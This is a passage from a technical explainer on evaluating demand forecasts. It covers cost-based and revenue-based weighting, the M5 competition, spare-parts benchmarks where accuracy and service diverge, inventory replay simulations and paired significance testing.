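The cost-minimizing quantile is 2/3, or 0.67, for products A and B and 400/450, or 0.89, for product C. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) derives that it is 0.5, the median, when the two costs are equal. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) reaches an equivalent rule for someone who buys protection against an uncertain loss. The total cost of the errors equals the pinball loss at the cost-minimizing quantile multiplied by the sum of the two costs, so the two measures always rank forecasts for a single product the same way.

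The table shows what different constant forecasts for product C would have cost over the four weeks.

| Forecast every week | Units over | Units under | WAPE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model 2) | 0 | 8 | 100% | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 2,050 |
| 2 (Model 1) | 3 | 3 | 75% | 1,350 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 75% | 650 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 400 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 150% | 600 |

Forecasting 4 instead of 2 cuts the cost from 1,350 to 400 but raises WAPE from 75% to 100%. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 have the same WAPE, although a forecast of 1 costs three times as much as a forecast of 3. The cheapest and most expensive forecasts in the table also have the same WAPE as each other.

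The example uses a forecast of 4 because that was the highest demand in the test weeks. A planner would not know this in advance and would have to estimate the 89% quantile from earlier data. Sales of the spare part averaged 2.4 units in the five weeks before the forecast origin. If demand followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the quantile would also be 4, but five weeks of data are very little evidence for that estimate.

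The cost comparison has to use the quantities the company would order. If its planners add safety stock to every forecast, treating the raw forecasts as orders exaggerates the cost of shortages under both models.

### Weighting by revenue

Revenue is the easiest weight to obtain, and it suits a company that mainly wants to predict its income. The best-known example is the M5 competition on Walmart sales, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. The organizers averaged the RMSSE of all series, weighting each by its dollar sales in the 28 days before the test period. They argued that a good method should be most accurate on the series with the highest dollar sales. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) still uses this weighted score as its main metric.

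The series cover 12 levels of detail, from single products in single stores up to Walmart's total sales. Each level adds up to the same total dollar sales, so each gets one twelfth of the weight. The organizers saw no reason to weight the levels differently, because the competition wasn't tied to a particular decision. The 154 series for stores, states, categories and other groups get 75% of the weight, and the 42,686 series for individual products get the other 25%. The series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

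Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested whether such a score ranks methods reliably. They split the product-store series into two random halves 76 times, ranked the submitted methods on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For the top five methods, the average rank correlation between halves was 0.29 under the M5 score, 0.58 when they dropped the revenue weights but still weighted each aggregation level equally, and 1.00 when they weighted all series equally.

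In tests by Hewamalage and colleagues, weighting by price made the scaled errors and sMAPE less stable. They conclude that it did so for every metric they tested, but the price-weighted MAE was more stable than the plain MAE in three of the four groups of methods they compared. They suggest the price-weighted MAE as an alternative to the M5 score because it is simply the error in dollars.

Weighting by revenue makes the overall score less stable because a few products dominate it. If product scores vary independently and by similar amounts, a weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average of 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …) products, where the weights w add up to 1. For example, if ten of a company's 1,000 products bring in half of its revenue in equal parts, and the other 990 split the rest equally, its revenue-weighted score is only as reliable as a plain average of about 40 products.

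Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless. They also found a compromise that combined only the lowest level, product-store series, and the highest, total sales. With a weight of about 5% on total sales, the ranking of the top 50 methods was nearly as stable as with product-store series alone.

Revenue is also a poor measure of the harm an error does. If products A, B and C brought in 60%, 25% and 15% of revenue before the forecast origin, the weighted RMSSE would be 0.57 for Model 1 and 0.46 for Model 2, so the company would choose Model 2 even though it costs almost twice as much. Kazemzadeh and Naderi similarly note that the medicine with the highest volume isn't automatically the most important for continuity of supply.

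### Other sources of weights

Margin is a better weight than revenue when the main harm is a lost sale, because a lost sale costs the company the margin. But margin leaves out the cost of surplus stock, which can be large for perishable goods. It also undervalues products that bring customers into the store or help keep a larger contract. A product sold below cost would get a negative weight, so the total score would improve as its forecasts got worse.

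Weights based on the cost of errors come closest to what the company cares about, and they can treat surpluses and shortages differently. Purchasing staff can usually estimate the cost of a leftover unit, but the cost of a shortage is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the customer waits, buys something else or leaves for good.

A fixed cost per unit is also a simplification. *Error measures* points out that two forecasts are equally good if later constraints turn them into the same plan. If product A ships only in pallets of 500, forecasts of 950 and 1,000 may lead to the same order, in which case the 50-unit difference costs nothing.

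A service commitment can replace an estimate of the shortage cost. A company that promises stock will last through 98% of weeks is acting as if a shortage cost 0.98/0.02 = 49 times as much as a surplus. For product C, with a surplus cost of 50, that implies a shortage cost of 2,450 instead of 400. If managers find that figure absurd, either the promise or the cost estimate is wrong.

This conversion works only for a promise about the share of periods without a shortage. Many contracts instead promise a fill rate, the share of units demanded that the company delivers from stock. With two spare parts in stock each week, the company would have run short in two of the four weeks but still delivered 5 of the 8 units, or 63%. Penalties may also start only below a threshold, so the first few missing units cost nothing and the next one costs a lot.

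Weighting segments equally is reasonable when nobody can defend more precise weights, and it keeps small segments from disappearing in the total. But the result then depends on how the company defines the segments. If A, B and C are separate segments, Model 2 has the better average MASE, 0.63 against 0.66. If A and B are combined into "regular products" and C becomes "spare parts", Model 1 has the better average, 0.68 against 0.72.

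In *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of spare-parts forecasts, the leading method also depended on how errors were pooled. A weighted moving average had the lowest MASE on one operator's order data, but a foundation model led when errors were pooled across all datasets.

### Gaming, changing weights and late segments

People who know the weights will put more effort into the heavily weighted products, as intended. But if they can also influence the weights, they can game the score, for example by moving a hard-to-forecast product into a lightly weighted segment. Someone who isn't judged on the score should therefore set the weights and assign products to segments.

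Some M5 competitors also exploited the heavy weight on totals by multiplying all their forecasts by a constant, which they called a magic number. The methods that finished second and fifth did this. Hewamalage and colleagues gave every method its ideal multiplier, chosen with knowledge of the test data. The rankings hardly changed on product-store series, where their rank correlation with the original rankings was 0.98, but changed much more on total sales, where it was 0.62. With sMAPE on the product-store series, the ideal multiplier for every method was zero, which means forecasting no sales at all.

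Analysts should fix the weights before the test period. WAPE instead weights products by their sales during the test period, so a product with an unexpected surge gains weight just when its forecast is furthest off. The M5 organizers avoided this by using earlier sales, but weights based on only the previous 28 days can miss seasonal changes. A toy retailer that calculated them at the end of October would give Christmas products too little weight for the weeks when they matter most. Sales from the same season a year earlier would be a better basis.

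When weights change from one year to the next, the score can change even if the forecasts are equally accurate. The company should recalculate last year's score with the new weights and publish both versions of that score, so that readers can compare the years.

Segments drawn after seeing the errors can also mislead. Suppose 100 products are equally hard to forecast, each with a WAPE that averages 30% and varies by chance from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ten worst products in one quarter will average about 39%. They will average about 30% in the next quarter even if nobody has done anything, so any attempt to fix them will appear to have worked. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want the rules for combining errors settled before the final test, and the segments should be settled then too.

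### Minimum standards for each segment

In a weighted total, a large improvement in one segment can offset a worse forecast in another. This is sometimes unacceptable, for example when a contract covers the second segment or a shortage there could injure someone. Raising that segment's weight makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A clearer approach is to set a minimum standard for each important segment, reject any model that fails one, and choose the remaining model with the lowest weighted total.

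The standard has to measure the harm the company wants to avoid. Suppose a model must beat the naive forecast on every product. On product C, Model 2 always forecasts zero spare parts, but it would pass if the standard used MAE, because its MAE is 2 units and the naive forecast's is 3. It would fail if the standard used cost, because its errors cost 3,200, compared with 2,700 for the naive forecast and 1,350 for Model 1. It would also fail a limit on bias, because it forecast none of the eight units that customers wanted.

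Comparing a new model with the current one by segment can reveal losses that a total hides. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCast*, tested a forecasting system for the Chinese retailer Alibaba that adds written information about holidays and promotions to a model of past sales. It lowered WAPE by 3.29 percentage points for categories sensitive to holidays and by 1.25 points for those sensitive to major sales events. But using the text everywhere raised WAPE by 1.68 points in periods of stable sales. Only two of the 15 test windows were stable periods, so a simple average would have hidden most of that loss. The system avoids this loss by ignoring the text when it isn't needed.

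The company can also use different models for different segments. With Model 2 for product A and Model 1 for products B and C, the total cost falls from 1,880 to 1,680. This removes the need to trade one segment against another, but with only four weeks of data, the choice of the best model for each segment would mostly reflect luck.

Prediction intervals need standards by segment too. If a company requires its 90% intervals to cover at least 85% of outcomes in every segment, intervals with true 90% coverage will miss that standard about 13% of the time in a segment with 20 independent outcomes, but only about 1% of the time in one with 200. For segments where shortages are expensive, the standard should also limit the share of actuals above the interval.

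Small segments need a different approach, and there are several ways to handle them:

- **Score more forecasts.** The analyst can use more forecast origins or a longer test period, as long as the segment hasn't changed much over that time.
- **Merge similar segments.** As with any segments, the grouping shouldn't depend on the outcomes.
- **Pull the estimate toward the average.** The analyst can combine a segment's own result with the company-wide result, giving the segment more weight as it collects more data. For example, suppose intervals cover 90% of outcomes across the company but only two of four in one segment. If the company-wide figure counts as 20 outcomes, the combined estimate is (4 × 50% + 20 × 90%) / 24 = 83%. With 100 outcomes and the same 50% coverage, it would be 57%.
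- **Review the misses one by one.** For a critical spare part, a list of every shortage and its cause is more useful than any percentage.

A small segment with a high weight also makes the total unstable. Most of Model 1's cost comes from being three spare parts short, at 400 dollars each. If customers had wanted 3 parts instead of 4 in week 2, Model 1's total cost would have fallen by 21%. If they had wanted no spare parts in any of the four weeks, Model 2 would have been cheaper, costing 330 dollars compared with 930 for Model 1.

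### When the mix of segments changes

A company's total error can get worse even when the error in every segment improves. The table shows an example with two segments over two quarters.

| Segment | Share of volume, first quarter | WAPE, first quarter | Share of volume, second quarter | WAPE, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady products | 90% | 10% | 60% | 9% |
| Promoted products | 10% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
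| Total | 100% | 14.0% | 100% | 23.4% |

Both segments have lower errors in the second quarter, but the total WAPE rises from 14.0% to 23.4% because the company sold far more of the products that are hard to forecast. This is a form of Simpson's paradox. In an example from *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), one group has a higher success rate than the other in both categories (18 of 60 against 4 of 20, and 14 of 20 against 36 of 60) but a lower rate overall (32 of 80 against 40 of 80).

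To separate the two effects, an analyst can recalculate the second quarter's total with the first quarter's volume shares, which gives 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 45% = 12.6%. Better forecasts therefore lowered the total by 1.4 points, and the change in mix raised it by 10.8. If the analyst uses the second quarter's shares for both quarters, the improvement from better forecasts is 2.6 points, from 26.0% to 23.4%. Both calculations are valid, so the company should pick one and use it consistently.

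The paradox can't arise when two models forecast the same products in the same periods, because the volume shares are then identical. It can arise if one model doesn't forecast products that are hard to forecast and the analyst scores each model only on the forecasts it made. The model with missing forecasts may then have the better total even if it is worse in every segment.

### When the costs are unknown

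A company often knows only roughly what a shortage costs, so the analyst can calculate the totals for a range of possible costs and find where the ranking changes. In the table, only the cost of one missing spare part varies.

| Cost of one missing spare part | Model 1: total cost | Model 2: total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 830 | 730 |
| 70 | 890 | 890 |
| 100 | 980 | 1,130 |
| 400 | 1,880 | 3,530 |
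| 1,000 | 3,680 | 8,330 |

Model 1 is cheaper whenever a missing spare part costs more than 70 dollars. If the purchasing department's estimates range from 200 to 1,000 dollars, the exact figure doesn't matter. If they range from 30 to 150 dollars, they don't show which model is cheaper, and the report should give the 70-dollar threshold so that managers can judge whether the actual cost is above or below it.

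The analyst can vary the shortage and surplus costs at once. If a surplus part costs s dollars, Model 1 is cheaper when a missing part costs more than 40 + 0.6 × s dollars. At a shortage cost of 400 dollars, Model 1 would still be cheaper if a surplus part cost 400 dollars instead of 50.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared seven forecasting models on inventory cost and found that their ranking barely changed as the shortage penalty varied. But each model's order equaled its point forecast whatever the penalty, so the test applied different penalties to the same errors, as the table above does. In practice, a company facing higher shortage costs would also order more, which could change the ranking.

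In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) let order quantities depend on holding and shortage costs. They set the holding cost at 1 per unit and the shortage cost at 4, 9 or 19, so the models had to forecast the 80%, 90% or 95% quantile of demand. On Royal Air Force spare parts, a Poisson model was the most expensive of four single methods at a shortage cost of 4, at 37.8 against 30.8 for the cheapest. At a shortage cost of 19 it was the cheapest, although two of the others were within 2% of it. It held the most stock of the four at the lowest shortage cost and the least at the highest.

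Small mistakes in the costs mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues changed the shortage cost by 10% or 20% in tests on Walmart data, the rankings stayed largely the same, though models with similar costs could still switch places. At a shortage cost of 9, the Poisson model cost slightly more than a combination of models tuned to minimize cost, but slightly less when the shortage cost was 20% lower. An analyst should therefore test a range as wide as the real uncertainty, which for shortage costs is often much more than 20%.

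Changing the price of a missing unit still assumes that every missing unit costs the same. The first missing spare part may stop a production line, while the fourth only delays a repair. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) offer a check for such cases in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. They prove that every metric consistent for a given quantile is a weighted sum of simple scores, one for each threshold of demand. Each simple score is zero when the forecast and the actual fall on the same side of the threshold. For the 89% quantile, it is 0.89 if only the actual is above the threshold and 0.11 if only the forecast is.

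The table shows the average penalties for product C over the four weeks.

| Threshold | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 units | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| More than 1 unit | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| More than 2 units | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| More than 3 units | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Model 1 is never worse than Model 2 at any threshold, so on these four weeks it is at least as good under every metric that is consistent for this quantile, however the company weights the thresholds. Ehm and colleagues call a plot of these scores a Murphy diagram. With real data the two models' lines often cross, and the company then has to decide which levels of demand matter most.

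## Evidence on whether the choice of metric changes decisions and results

On the three-product dataset, MAPE ranks Model 1 first and WAPE ranks Model 2 first. Twelve invented forecasts can't show how often the choice of metric changes the ranking of real methods, or whether the method with the better score also saves money. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with data on goods that companies keep in stock.

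### How often metrics rank methods differently

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) is a large-scale comparison of the measures most common in research and practice. It found only small differences in how they rank forecasting methods on average, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

Some agreement between metrics follows from arithmetic. On a single series, MAE, MASE, WAPE and the relative MAE always rank methods in the same order. Across several series, their rankings can differ only because they weight the series differently. Ranking the methods on each series and then averaging the ranks weights every series equally, which removes the difference.

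*Profit-oriented sales forecasting* (Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues, 2020) compared 26 models on 35 monthly sales series, 20 of them from Coca-Cola, and found that MAPE, RMSE and MASE ranked the models almost identically. The best model, a seasonal version of ARIMA, had an average rank of 10.45 under MAPE, 10.47 under RMSE and 10.48 under MASE. But the study ranked the models separately on each of 840 forecasts, and for a single forecast all three metrics order the models by absolute error, so the metrics could hardly have disagreed.

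Rankings of forecasting methods differ more between metrics when the metrics also weight the series differently. Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 methods in the M5 competition by nine measures and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. For the unweighted measures, they averaged the errors within each of the 12 aggregation levels and then across levels.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
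|---|---|
| MASE and RMSSE | 0.94 |
| MASE and sMAPE | 0.89 |
| MASE and WAPE | 0.73 |
| MASE and the official M5 score | 0.70 |
| sMAPE and the official M5 score | 0.49 |
| sMAPE and price-weighted MAE | 0.01 |

Similar measures agreed closely here too, but the rankings by sMAPE and by error in dollars were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Some of the disagreement between measures is noise. The M5 score's rankings on two random halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.56, not much higher than the score's 0.49 correlation with sMAPE. Noise can't explain the 0.01, because sMAPE and error in dollars both gave more stable rankings than the M5 score.

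The test period affected the rankings even more than the choice of metric. Hewamalage and colleagues split the 28 test days in half and ranked the methods on each half. Across all levels, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.20 and 0.10 for every measure, compared with 0.40 to 0.91 for individual products in individual stores. The two halves also differ in horizon, so the rankings may have changed partly because some methods are better close to the forecast origin than further out.

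An average over many series may also be a poor guide for a firm that sells mostly slow-moving products. The common metrics agree closely on steady products, so they will also agree closely across a collection made up largely of steady series. They disagree on slow-moving products, which make up most of a spare-parts distributor's range, because MAE can favor a forecast of zero, MAPE drops the weeks without sales, and squared error favors the mean.

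Van Calster and colleagues also ranked the models by expected profit. Their formula multiplies volume by margin and deducts 1.5% for each percentage point of forecast error, with no deduction for errors under 1%. The top four models were the same as under MAPE, in the same order, but the seasonal naive forecast fell from 7th to 12th. Because this formula is still applied to forecast errors, researchers have to simulate the decisions that depend on a forecast to find out how it affects costs.

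### A spare-parts contract where the ranking reversed

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan tested whether accurate forecasts led to good service at a company that supplies spare parts under contract. The company is judged on complete orders, so an order for five different parts fails if any of them is missing. Demand is sparse, with no orders in 70% of the monthly records.

They ran 38 methods, from the naive forecast to foundation models, and fed every method's forecasts into the same order-up-to policy. Under such a policy, the company orders enough at each review to bring stock on hand plus stock on order up to a target level. Their target was:

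target = 7 × monthly forecast + z × √7 × standard deviation

The 7 months are a six-month lead time plus one month between reviews. The safety factor z depends on the service target and is 0.84 for 80%. The researchers then replayed 20,330 real orders for 3,828 parts and counted how many the company could have filled completely.

More accurate methods tended to give worse service. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26, and it stayed negative at every service target from 70% to 95%. Keeping only one method from each of the eight classes, so that near-duplicates didn't count several times, gave a correlation of −0.88, although eight methods is a small sample.

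| Method | MASE (modified) | Orders filled completely | Stock relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB (a Croston variant) | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

ADIDA forecasts total demand over longer periods and then splits the total into months. It had one of the worst accuracy scores of the 38 methods, but its forecasts led to more filled orders than those of any other method in the table.

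Much of this comes from the ordering rule. Raising the forecast by one unit a month raises the target by seven units, so over-forecasting in effect adds to the safety stock the rule provides, and under-forecasting reduces it. Croston's method keeps forecasting some demand in months when nobody orders. Those months account for more than half of its absolute error, compared with about a quarter for the naive forecast. MASE counts this as error, but it means the parts are in stock when an order arrives. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts for a year were on average 8.9 units too high per part, while TimesFM's were 8.3 units too low.

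Shortages do more harm when a company ships only complete orders, because one missing part holds up the whole order. If each part is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company can fill only 59% of five-part orders. At 97% availability, it can fill 86%. Choosing forecasts by MASE tends to make shortages more likely, because MASE favors the median, which is usually below the mean when demand is sparse and lumpy.

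Chin and colleagues also corrected the bias of one foundation model, Chronos-2, without retraining it. The model rescales each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For a part that rarely sells, that average is far below the size of a typical order, so they calculated both statistics from only the months with demand. Forecasts over the lead time went from an average of 2.52 units too low to 0.10 too low, and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%, although MASE worsened from 0.831 to 0.948. The gain came from removing under-forecasting rather than from deliberate over-forecasting. The corrected model still only matched the naive forecast on complete orders.

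### How far the reversal holds

The result depends on several features of the benchmark. Its nonstandard MASE divides each part's error over a six-month window by the error of a three-month average in the same window, and uses the raw error when that divisor is zero. Scaling the errors differently hardly changed the ranking, but pooling them differently does change which method leads. All of these measures use absolute error, so the reversal is not evidence against squared error or the pinball loss at a high quantile.

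Every method also used the same safety factor. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the factor that minimized its cost, the correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). When they gave each method the factor that maximized its service, the correlation was −0.38. The reversal is therefore strongest for a company that applies one safety factor to whatever forecast it receives, as ordering software often does.

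The evidence also comes from one contract. To compare it with public data, which has no multi-part orders, the benchmark used a simpler measure of service based on how often each part's demand was met in full. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was −0.58 for the contract, −0.17 for Royal Air Force spare parts and +0.36 for M5 retail products. The more accurate methods tended to give better service only on the M5 products, which had few months without sales.

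Finally, the service figure doesn't account for extra stock. ADIDA's 91% service required about 49% more stock than the naive forecast, while TimesFM held 63% less. Chin and colleagues showed this trade-off by multiplying TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by a constant. Multiplying by 0.75 gave the lowest MASE and met demand in full in 58.5% of the periods with demand, compared with 63.6% for the unchanged forecasts. Multiplying by 1.39, which removed the bias, achieved 67.7% but required 76% more stock. Whether four extra points of service are worth that much stock depends on the cost of a shortage, which neither MASE nor the service figure measures.

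Other work on spare parts also finds that the most accurate method isn't always the cheapest. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026), a simulation with synthetic demand, the machine-learning models XGBoost and random forest had the best accuracy scores, but Croston's method and its variants could cost substantially less. Wang and colleagues report a pronounced trade-off between competing metrics when methods were used singly, and a smaller one when they were combined.

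### Where accuracy and inventory results agree

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) also used the M5 data, to simulate holding, ordering and lost-sales costs under several versions of the order-up-to policy. It found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best one, especially for intermittent products and for short lead times and review periods.

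This may be because the cost-minimizing quantile moves up from the median as lost sales become more expensive, and a method that forecasts the middle of the distribution well can still forecast the upper end poorly.

In a related simulation on the M5 data, *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but that optimizing the stock policy could save more. A company that has never reviewed its safety stocks may gain more from doing that than from changing its forecasting method.

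Monthly industrial data also show a positive link. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, took 334 series from the M3 competition, a predecessor of M4 and M5. They forecast up to 12 months ahead with 11 methods, starting from 36 months of history and moving the origin forward a month at a time. They used the forecasts in an order-up-to policy with lead times of up to 12 months and service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Their inventory score, where lower is better, combines holding cost, order variance and the service level achieved, each relative to the average method.

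| Method | MASE (rank) | Inventory score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ETS and automatic ARIMA | 0.827 (1) | 0.962 (3) |
| MAPA | 0.832 (2) | 0.930 (1) |
| ETS | 0.851 (3) | 0.991 (7) |
| Theta | 0.862 (4) | 0.952 (2) |
| Naive | 0.945 (9) | 1.819 (11) |
| Holt-Winters | 0.960 (10) | 1.183 (10) |
| Holt | 0.961 (11) | 1.134 (9) |

ETS is automatically selected exponential smoothing, and MAPA combines forecasts made from monthly, quarterly and other totals. Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between MASE and the inventory score is 0.78. The three least accurate methods are also the three worst for inventory. But ETS ranks third on MASE and seventh on inventory, and the naive forecast's MASE is only 14% higher than the best MASE, while its inventory score is almost twice the best inventory score.

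The naive forecast does so badly because it makes orders swing. With a constant safety stock, each order equals the latest demand plus the change in the forecast for the whole lead time. If monthly demand rises from 100 to 110 and the lead time is six months, the naive forecast for the lead time rises from 600 to 660, so the company orders 110 + 60 = 170 units. If demand then falls back to 100, it orders 100 − 60 = 40. Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. Accuracy metrics don't measure it because they don't compare one forecast with the next.

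The inventory score weights its three parts equally, which few firms would do, but the rankings changed little under 1,000 other sets of weights. The series have little in common with spare-parts demand, and only 256 of the 334 clearly represent sales, shipments or production.

Small gains in accuracy can have large effects on stock. *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, 2010) studied planners' manual adjustments to software forecasts for fast-selling pharmaceutical products, measuring stock volumes and service levels as well as accuracy. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, it showed that small improvements in accuracy from the adjustments could mean large reductions in inventory. Their own results on the M3 data agree, with methods differing more clearly in the inventory score than in accuracy. A company could therefore be wrong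 to dismiss a one or two percent improvement in MASE as trivial.

### Fitting a model to service instead of accuracy

If accuracy is an imperfect guide to inventory results, a company can try fitting its model to those results directly. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, tested this on 229 products from a British maker of household cleaning and personal hygiene goods. They had 173 weeks of sales and kept the last 52 for testing. They used simple exponential smoothing for every forecast and varied only how they chose its two parameters.

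Forecasters usually choose the parameters that minimize the average squared error on past data. Kourentzes and colleagues instead simulated the company's stock over the past data for each candidate set of parameters. They chose the set whose simulated service level, the share of periods without a shortage, came closest to the target. The table shows the test results relative to the usual fit.

| Lead time | Service target | Error in lead-time demand | Size of the bias |
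|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | +8.6% | −32.2% |
| 3 weeks | 95% | +8.6% | −47.6% |
| 3 weeks | 99% | +15.7% | −62.4% |
| 5 weeks | 90% | +2.8% | −25.5% |
| 5 weeks | 95% | +3.1% | −36.8% |
| 5 weeks | 99% | +8.9% | −52.7% |

The new fit's forecasts were less accurate but also less biased in every case. The paper's conclusion gives the loss of accuracy as up to 9%, but the loss reaches almost 16% in its results for the three-week lead time. The new fit brought service closer to the target than any of the four squared-error fits did. It needed slightly more stock but also offered the best trade-off between stock and shortages, so the extra stock does not fully explain the improvement.

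An earlier study by Sanders and Graman, cited by Kourentzes and colleagues, found that bias affected the resulting decisions much more than accuracy did. One reason is that random errors partly cancel out over a lead time, while a steady bias adds up. An under-forecast of 10 units every week becomes 50 units over five weeks.

The method's search for parameters can get stuck at a poor solution, so the software has to restart it from many points. The company also has to refit the model whenever its service target changes, and forecasts tuned to one target may not suit budgeting or other uses. The evidence comes from a single manufacturer.

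### Replaying past forecasts through the ordering rule

A company can run the same kind of simulation on its own records, without fitting anything new:

1. Collect the forecasts as originally issued, or recreate them from successive origins using only the data available at each one. Collect demand, lead times, pack sizes and capacity limits for the same period.
2. Write down the ordering rule that planners follow, including how they set safety stock.
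3. Give every method the same starting stock and the same orders already on the way.
4. Go through the periods in order. In each one, add the deliveries that arrive, subtract demand, record what is left over or missing, and place the next order using the forecast available at that moment.
5. Leave at least the first lead time out of the results, because none of the new orders has arrived by then.
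6. Add up the costs and compare the methods.
7. Repeat the replay with safety stocks tuned separately for each method on earlier data, and with different shortage costs.

*FAME* (2026) describes such a replay for a system that feeds forecasts into replenishment planning. Only the forecast changed between runs. The ordering policy, capacity limits and records of which products were available stayed the same, so any difference in stock or shortages came from the forecast.

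The costs should match the business. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) adds up holding costs, shortage costs and a charge for the variance of orders, which would penalize the naive forecast's swings. *Beyond Accuracy* reports cost together with the fill rate. Its simplest replay treats each period separately, with no leftover stock carried forward, which suits fresh food better than spare parts.

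Product C from the three-product dataset shows why step 7 matters. Suppose new orders arrive before the following week and leftover parts stay usable. Storing a leftover part costs 5 dollars a week, while each missing part costs 400 dollars and the sale is lost. Model 1 always forecasts 2 parts and Model 2 always forecasts 0. The company stocks up to the forecast plus a safety stock.

| Safety stock | Model 1: stock level | Model 1: cost | Model 2: stock level | Model 2: cost |
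|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,215 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 2 | 1,215 |
| 4 | 6 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

With a safety stock of 2, Model 1 is far cheaper. With a safety stock of 4, Model 2 is cheaper, because the safety stock makes up for its bias, while using Model 1 leaves the company with more stock than it needs. If the company tunes the safety stock for each model, it ends up with 4 parts on the shelf either way, and the costs are the same. A replay with one fixed safety stock may therefore favor whichever method has a bias that suits that safety stock.

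If the company recorded only sales, a replay also treats sales capped by stock as true demand, and more data can't fix this. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) simulated the problem by using one M5 series as true demand and recording only what a shop sold. After a poor forecast in the fifth week led to lost sales, standard exponential smoothing never recovered, and a replay on the recorded sales would not show the damage.

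A replay also leaves out people's reactions. Planners override orders that look wrong, suppliers ration deliveries when orders swing, and customers who find an empty shelf may not return. FAME's description states that its inventory results come from an offline replay, not a live trial. A company that can tolerate a mistake on some of its products can follow the replay with a live trial, using the new method for some of those products and the old method for the others.

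### When a metric can stand in for cost

An accuracy metric is usually enough to choose a forecasting method when products sell steadily and a surplus costs about as much as a shortage. Safety stock should also be based on each method's own errors at the right horizon, so that larger errors automatically lead to more stock. The metric still has to suit the number that the stocking rule uses, and the analyst should check bias separately. Under those conditions, replaying past stocking decisions with each method's forecasts will probably confirm the metric's ranking and add little.

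For steady products, accuracy can also help rule out weak methods when the costs are less balanced. On the M3 series, dropping the three least accurate methods would have removed the three worst for inventory. Accuracy was less useful for choosing among the remaining eight, where how much the forecasts moved from month to month also mattered. A company could shortlist a few methods by accuracy and choose between them with a replay.

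Shortlisting methods by accuracy is dangerous for slow sellers with expensive shortages. In the spare-parts benchmark, Croston ranked 35th of 38 on MASE and ADIDA 37th, so an accuracy shortlist would have excluded two of the methods that met the service target. For these products, the analyst should use the pinball loss to score the quantile that determines the order, and replay every serious candidate. The pinball loss matches the cost exactly only when each period stands alone and every missing unit costs the same. When lead times are long, stock carries over, or an order fails if one item is missing, the company needs the replay to find out which forecast is cheaper.

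## Testing whether a difference is real, and reporting the evaluation

Two forecasts will almost always differ in measured accuracy, if only by chance. An analyst can use the Diebold-Mariano test, introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), to check whether the difference is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce.

### The paired comparison, step by step

1. Choose a loss, such as absolute error, squared error or cost, and calculate it for both forecasts in every test period.
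2. Subtract one forecast's loss from the other's in each period.
3. Average these differences.
4. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of periods. This gives the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the average.
5. Divide the average difference by the standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the result falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only about 5% of the time.

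Suppose a new forecast's weekly loss is 1.2 units lower on average than the old one's, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 6. Over 52 weeks the standard error is 6/√52 = 0.83 and the test statistic is 1.4, so luck could easily explain the gap. Over 208 weeks the same gap gives a test statistic of 2.9, which is strong evidence that the difference is real. The 95% range for the true gain is about −0.4 to 2.8 units after 52 weeks and 0.4 to 2.0 after 208. Reporting the range is more useful to a manager than calling the gain "significant", because the range also shows whether the gain is large enough to matter.

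The pairing matters because both forecasts tend to do badly in the same weeks, and subtracting one loss from the other removes that shared difficulty. If each forecast's weekly loss had a standard deviation of 20 units, treating the losses as unrelated samples would give a test statistic of only 0.3 after 52 weeks.

### Correcting for errors that overlap

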